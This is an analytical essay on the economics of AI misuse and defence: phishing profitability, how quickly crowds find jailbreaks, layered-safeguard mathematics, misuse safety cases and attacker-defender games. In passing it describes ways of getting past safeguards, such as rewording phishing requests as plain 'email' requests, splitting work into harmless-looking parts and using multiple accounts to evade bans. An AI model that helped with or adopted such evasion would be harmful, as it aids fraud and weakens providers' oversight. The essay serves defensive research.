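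*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, which makes a click worth $3.20. At that value, the costs above make tailoring by AI profitable but not tailoring by hand. The same is true at the paper's low and high conversion rates of 0.6% and 7.9%. However, these rates come from legitimate marketing, because the paper found no credible figures for fraud.

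Phishers who use AI still need scale. The 2024 study estimates that building the tool takes $16,120 of skilled work, which a phisher would recover by targeting 10,213 people at the middle conversion rate. This assumes that 54% of targets click, a rate the researchers measured on a small group of volunteers, in an experiment with only 101 people across four groups. The same rate appears in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). At the 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found, the profit per email falls from $1.58 to about 18 cents, and the phisher would need about 90,000 targets.

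The margin is only 18 cents, so a small rise in the cost of each email could end the business. But providers can do little to raise that cost. Czybik and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own computers. In the 2024 study, most hosted models complied once the researchers asked for an "email" instead of a "phishing email", since a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intentions.

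Personalising emails more deeply may not help attackers much. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), the deepest of four levels of personalisation raised participants' ratings of how convincing an email was by only 7.6 points out of 100. Attackers who gain access still have to turn it into money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

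AI could make that last step cheaper too. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for anything a criminal could use. The models found over 600 passwords, twice as many as an ordinary search tool, and without human help they uncovered an affair that could be used for blackmail. The search cost $60 to $100, versus $1.50 for the ordinary tool, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) later put the model fees for a complete automated extortion attempt at about $0.70, which would make small victims worth attacking.

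Carlini and colleagues expect the same change in which software attackers target. If a flaw costs $50,000 to find and each victim is worth $1, attacking a program with 10,000 users loses $40,000. If AI finds the flaw for $5,000, the same attack makes a profit of $5,000. Small targets have relied on attackers' costs more than on their own defences, so they lose the most protection when those costs fall.

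### A thousand people looking for the same jailbreak

Numbers help attackers in another way. In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. Suppose that is the average time one person would need. If N people search independently for t hours each, then

**chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − e^(−N × t / 3,700)**

With 1,000 people searching, the first success comes after an average of 3.7 hours each. There is a 63% chance that somebody has succeeded by then, and a 95% chance after about 11 hours. The total effort is still 3,700 hours, worth $740,000 at $200 an hour, but each person's share is about $740. Plenty of people would spend an afternoon on this out of curiosity. If the person who succeeds posts the result, attackers who would never have searched can use it.

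The calculation holds only if every hour has the same chance of success, no matter who works it or what came before. That is unlikely if people first have to learn how the safeguards behave. If everyone needs 20 hours of practice before having any chance, the first success comes after each person has worked about 24 hours, and the group works 24,000 hours instead of 3,700. The successes in the demonstration all came late in the week, as one would expect if searchers were learning.

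The formula also assumes that nobody repeats anyone else's work. If 1,000 people read the same forum and pursue only 50 different ideas, they may be no faster than 50 independent searchers, who would need 74 hours each. The provider can also interrupt the search by banning accounts or fixing weaknesses that somebody has partly exploited. But a few unusually skilled people could make the first success come sooner than the average suggests.

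Even the starting figure is uncertain, because it is based on one success. A 95% confidence interval for the average search time is about 660 to 146,000 hours.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines what layered defences can do against large numbers. The paper is about breaking into computer networks, but the mathematics also applies to a model's safeguards. If each of n independent layers fails with probability p, and an attempt must get through all of them at once, then

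**chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N**

The table extends ARI's example, in which each layer stops 90% of attacks, to larger numbers of attempts.

| Layers | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Each additional layer of defense offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, which is encouraging for defenders. Identical attempts would be even less of a threat, because they would succeed or fail together.

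Attackers who learn are much more dangerous. If a layer stays broken for an attacker once they have found a way past it, they can defeat the layers one at a time. With n layers and a probability p of getting past each one on a given attempt, this takes an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts. For five layers that each stop 90% of attempts, that is 45 failures, whereas an attacker who had to beat all five at once would need about 100,000 attempts.

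The layers now mainly give the defender time to notice the attacker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, about 10% of attackers get through 45 attempts undetected. In Lohn's own example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with the same 5% chance of detection. The chance that any of them succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers roughly doubles that chance, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to about 2 in 100 million.

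These results hold only if the layers are independent and the defender repairs everything a detected attacker has broken. Lohn counts an attacker who returns after detection as an additional attacker. If each of the 100,000 attackers had ten accounts, the chance of a breach would rise to about 36%, so the price of a new account affects how many layers a provider needs.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

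A provider can measure how long skilled testers take to break its safeguards, but it needs to know how much harm those safeguards prevent. In an appendix to their study of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues offer a simple way to connect the two. They imagine a weapon project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step with a fully detailed answer from the model, and a 50% chance with half the detail.

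The researchers' best tester suggested that an attacker facing the classifiers would get a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. Over 50 steps,

**without classifiers: 0.95^50 ≈ 7.7%**

**with classifiers: 0.77^50 ≈ 0.0002%**

By slightly lowering the chance of success at each step, the classifiers make failure nearly certain. They reduce the overall chance of success about 36,000-fold, which the researchers round up to five orders of magnitude.

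Nearly all of this reduction depends on assuming that one failure ends the project. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the overall chance of success becomes about 88% without classifiers and 6.6% with them, and the reduction shrinks from 36,000-fold to 13-fold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could probably recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Their 60% figure also comes from the early prototype, which was too strict for commercial use. But that figure probably overstates what a typical attacker could do, because it reflects the best of more than 100 testers.

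A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one whose main claim is that a model with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. It assumes the attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who work on a project for more than two weeks.

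The calculation needs these inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers are willing to work | A survey of experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, without AI | Expert judgement |
| The same chance with an unguarded model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
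| Requests an attacker would make per day | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests | Testers' results |

To produce the last input, experts write a set of harmful requests and testers try to get them answered. After each hour, the developer records how many requests each tester has completed. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one to their total. A separate team measures that time.

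The developer then assumes that attackers follow the same path as they would with an unguarded model, only more slowly. If a stage takes six weeks with the unguarded model, and its requests take another six weeks of jailbreaking, the attacker reaches that stage after 12 weeks. Some will have given up by then. For each situation,

**expected harm per year = attempts × damage × average chance of success**

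The added risk is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI. In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and the safeguards double the time everything takes.

| Time attackers will spend | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with an unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
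| 12 weeks | 25% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 40 weeks | 5% | 0.2% | 5% | 2% |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **$2.5 million** | **$114 million** | **$32.8 million** |

The safeguards cut the added risk from about $112 million to $30 million. If the developer's limit is $50 million, it can release the model. But the most patient attackers, assumed to be 5% of the total, account for 61% of the remaining harm, and nobody knows their true share. If it is 15%, with correspondingly fewer attackers in the four-week group, the added risk is $66 million and the developer should not release the model. Years of careful testing would not reveal the true share, because the testers' results are the same in both cases.

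This is probably the weakest premise, but others are doubtful too. Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent and their number as fixed, although a public jailbreak could help many attackers at once and encourage new ones. They also assume attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but a real attacker might divide the work into harmless-looking parts. The testers can't use illegal methods such as stolen identities, so experts must guess how much time those would save. Like Redwood Research's argument, their argument fails if a few answers are all an attacker needs, and it doesn't cover skilled groups.

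The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and suggest choosing cautious values. They also have the developer keep testing after release, search for jailbreaks online, and correct the safeguards within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. That would give the developer enough time to correct the safeguards, but the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers.

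### Games in which the provider moves first

Providers choose their safeguards before they know who will attack, and attackers respond to what they find. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The leader predicts how followers would respond to each possible policy, then commits to the one with the best result for itself.

The 1,000 fraudsters can serve as followers. Without a new safeguard, they do $5 million of harm. If a mild safeguard raises each fraudster's costs by $250 and costs honest users $1.25 million in total, half the fraudsters stay and the total cost to society is $3.75 million. If a stricter one raises each fraudster's costs by $400 and costs honest users $3.2 million, only 200 fraudsters stay, but the total is $4.2 million. The provider should choose the milder safeguard, although the stricter one stops more crime. Adding the five killers wouldn't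 change the choice, because neither safeguard affects them.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies this kind of game to a single conversation. The defender chooses whether to answer a prompt, reject it or redirect the user, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next prompt. A polite redirection may look safe but give the attacker an opening for a follow-up question. The proposed defence therefore searches through prompts the attacker might try next and blocks those that lead to a jailbreak. Han and Zhu consider a conversation stable when small changes to a prompt no longer help the attacker.

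A provider can use Han and Zhu's game to help find weaknesses, but not to predict which attackers will give up. In the game, the attacker gains 1 point from a jailbreak, the defender loses 1, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. The attacker loses no points for a failed attempt and so has no reason to stop. The defender also loses none for blocking an honest user, so it could do no better than to reject everything.

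The game also has only one attacker, and both players see everything that has happened. A real provider doesn't know whether a user is an attacker, and a real attacker has to discover the safeguards by triggering them. Many attackers may pool what they learn, while several providers choose safeguards separately. A game that included all of this would be more realistic, but it would need the same information that the safety case is missing, which is how many attackers there are and how much each is willing to spend.

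### Measuring how misuse responds to cost

Economists would summarise how attackers respond to rising costs as an elasticity, the percentage change in misuse divided by the percentage change in its cost. If a 50% rise in cost reduces misuse by 20%, the elasticity is −0.4. No provider has published this elasticity, but providers could estimate it for common kinds of misuse.

Providers could start with records of how long blocked users keep trying. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 suspected fraudsters, of whom 300 try again, 60 are still trying after ten blocks and 5 after a hundred. These records would show directly how much effort these attackers are willing to spend, which Clymer and colleagues have to estimate from a survey. The provider would need to link accounts reliably, or someone who returned under another name would look like someone who gave up.

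A provider could also start a safeguard such as identity checks three months earlier in some countries than in others, then compare how misuse changed in the two groups. Researchers made a similar comparison of attacks on the UK and the US during the police advertising campaign against booters. Anthropic could similarly study the effect of charging for some blocked requests if it recorded how often suspected copiers tried before and after the charge began.

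Deterrence is hard to measure, mainly because a new safeguard usually changes how much misuse is detected as well as how attackers behave. A better classifier may catch more misuse while deterring some of it, so recorded misuse could rise even as actual misuse fell. Running the old classifier silently alongside the new one would give the provider a consistent count, at least until attackers learned to evade the old one. The provider would also need figures from other companies to tell how many attackers had moved to their services instead of giving up.

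When police seize a marketplace for jailbreaks or accounts, they could also use its records to compare sales before and after each price change. A fall in sales after a small price rise would suggest that most customers had thin margins.

None of these methods would work for people who want to kill on a large scale, because there are too few such people. If a country averaged four serious attempts a year, a safeguard that halved the number would bring the average down to two. But even without the safeguard, about 24% of years would have two or fewer attempts by chance, so it would take many years of records to tell whether the safeguard had worked.
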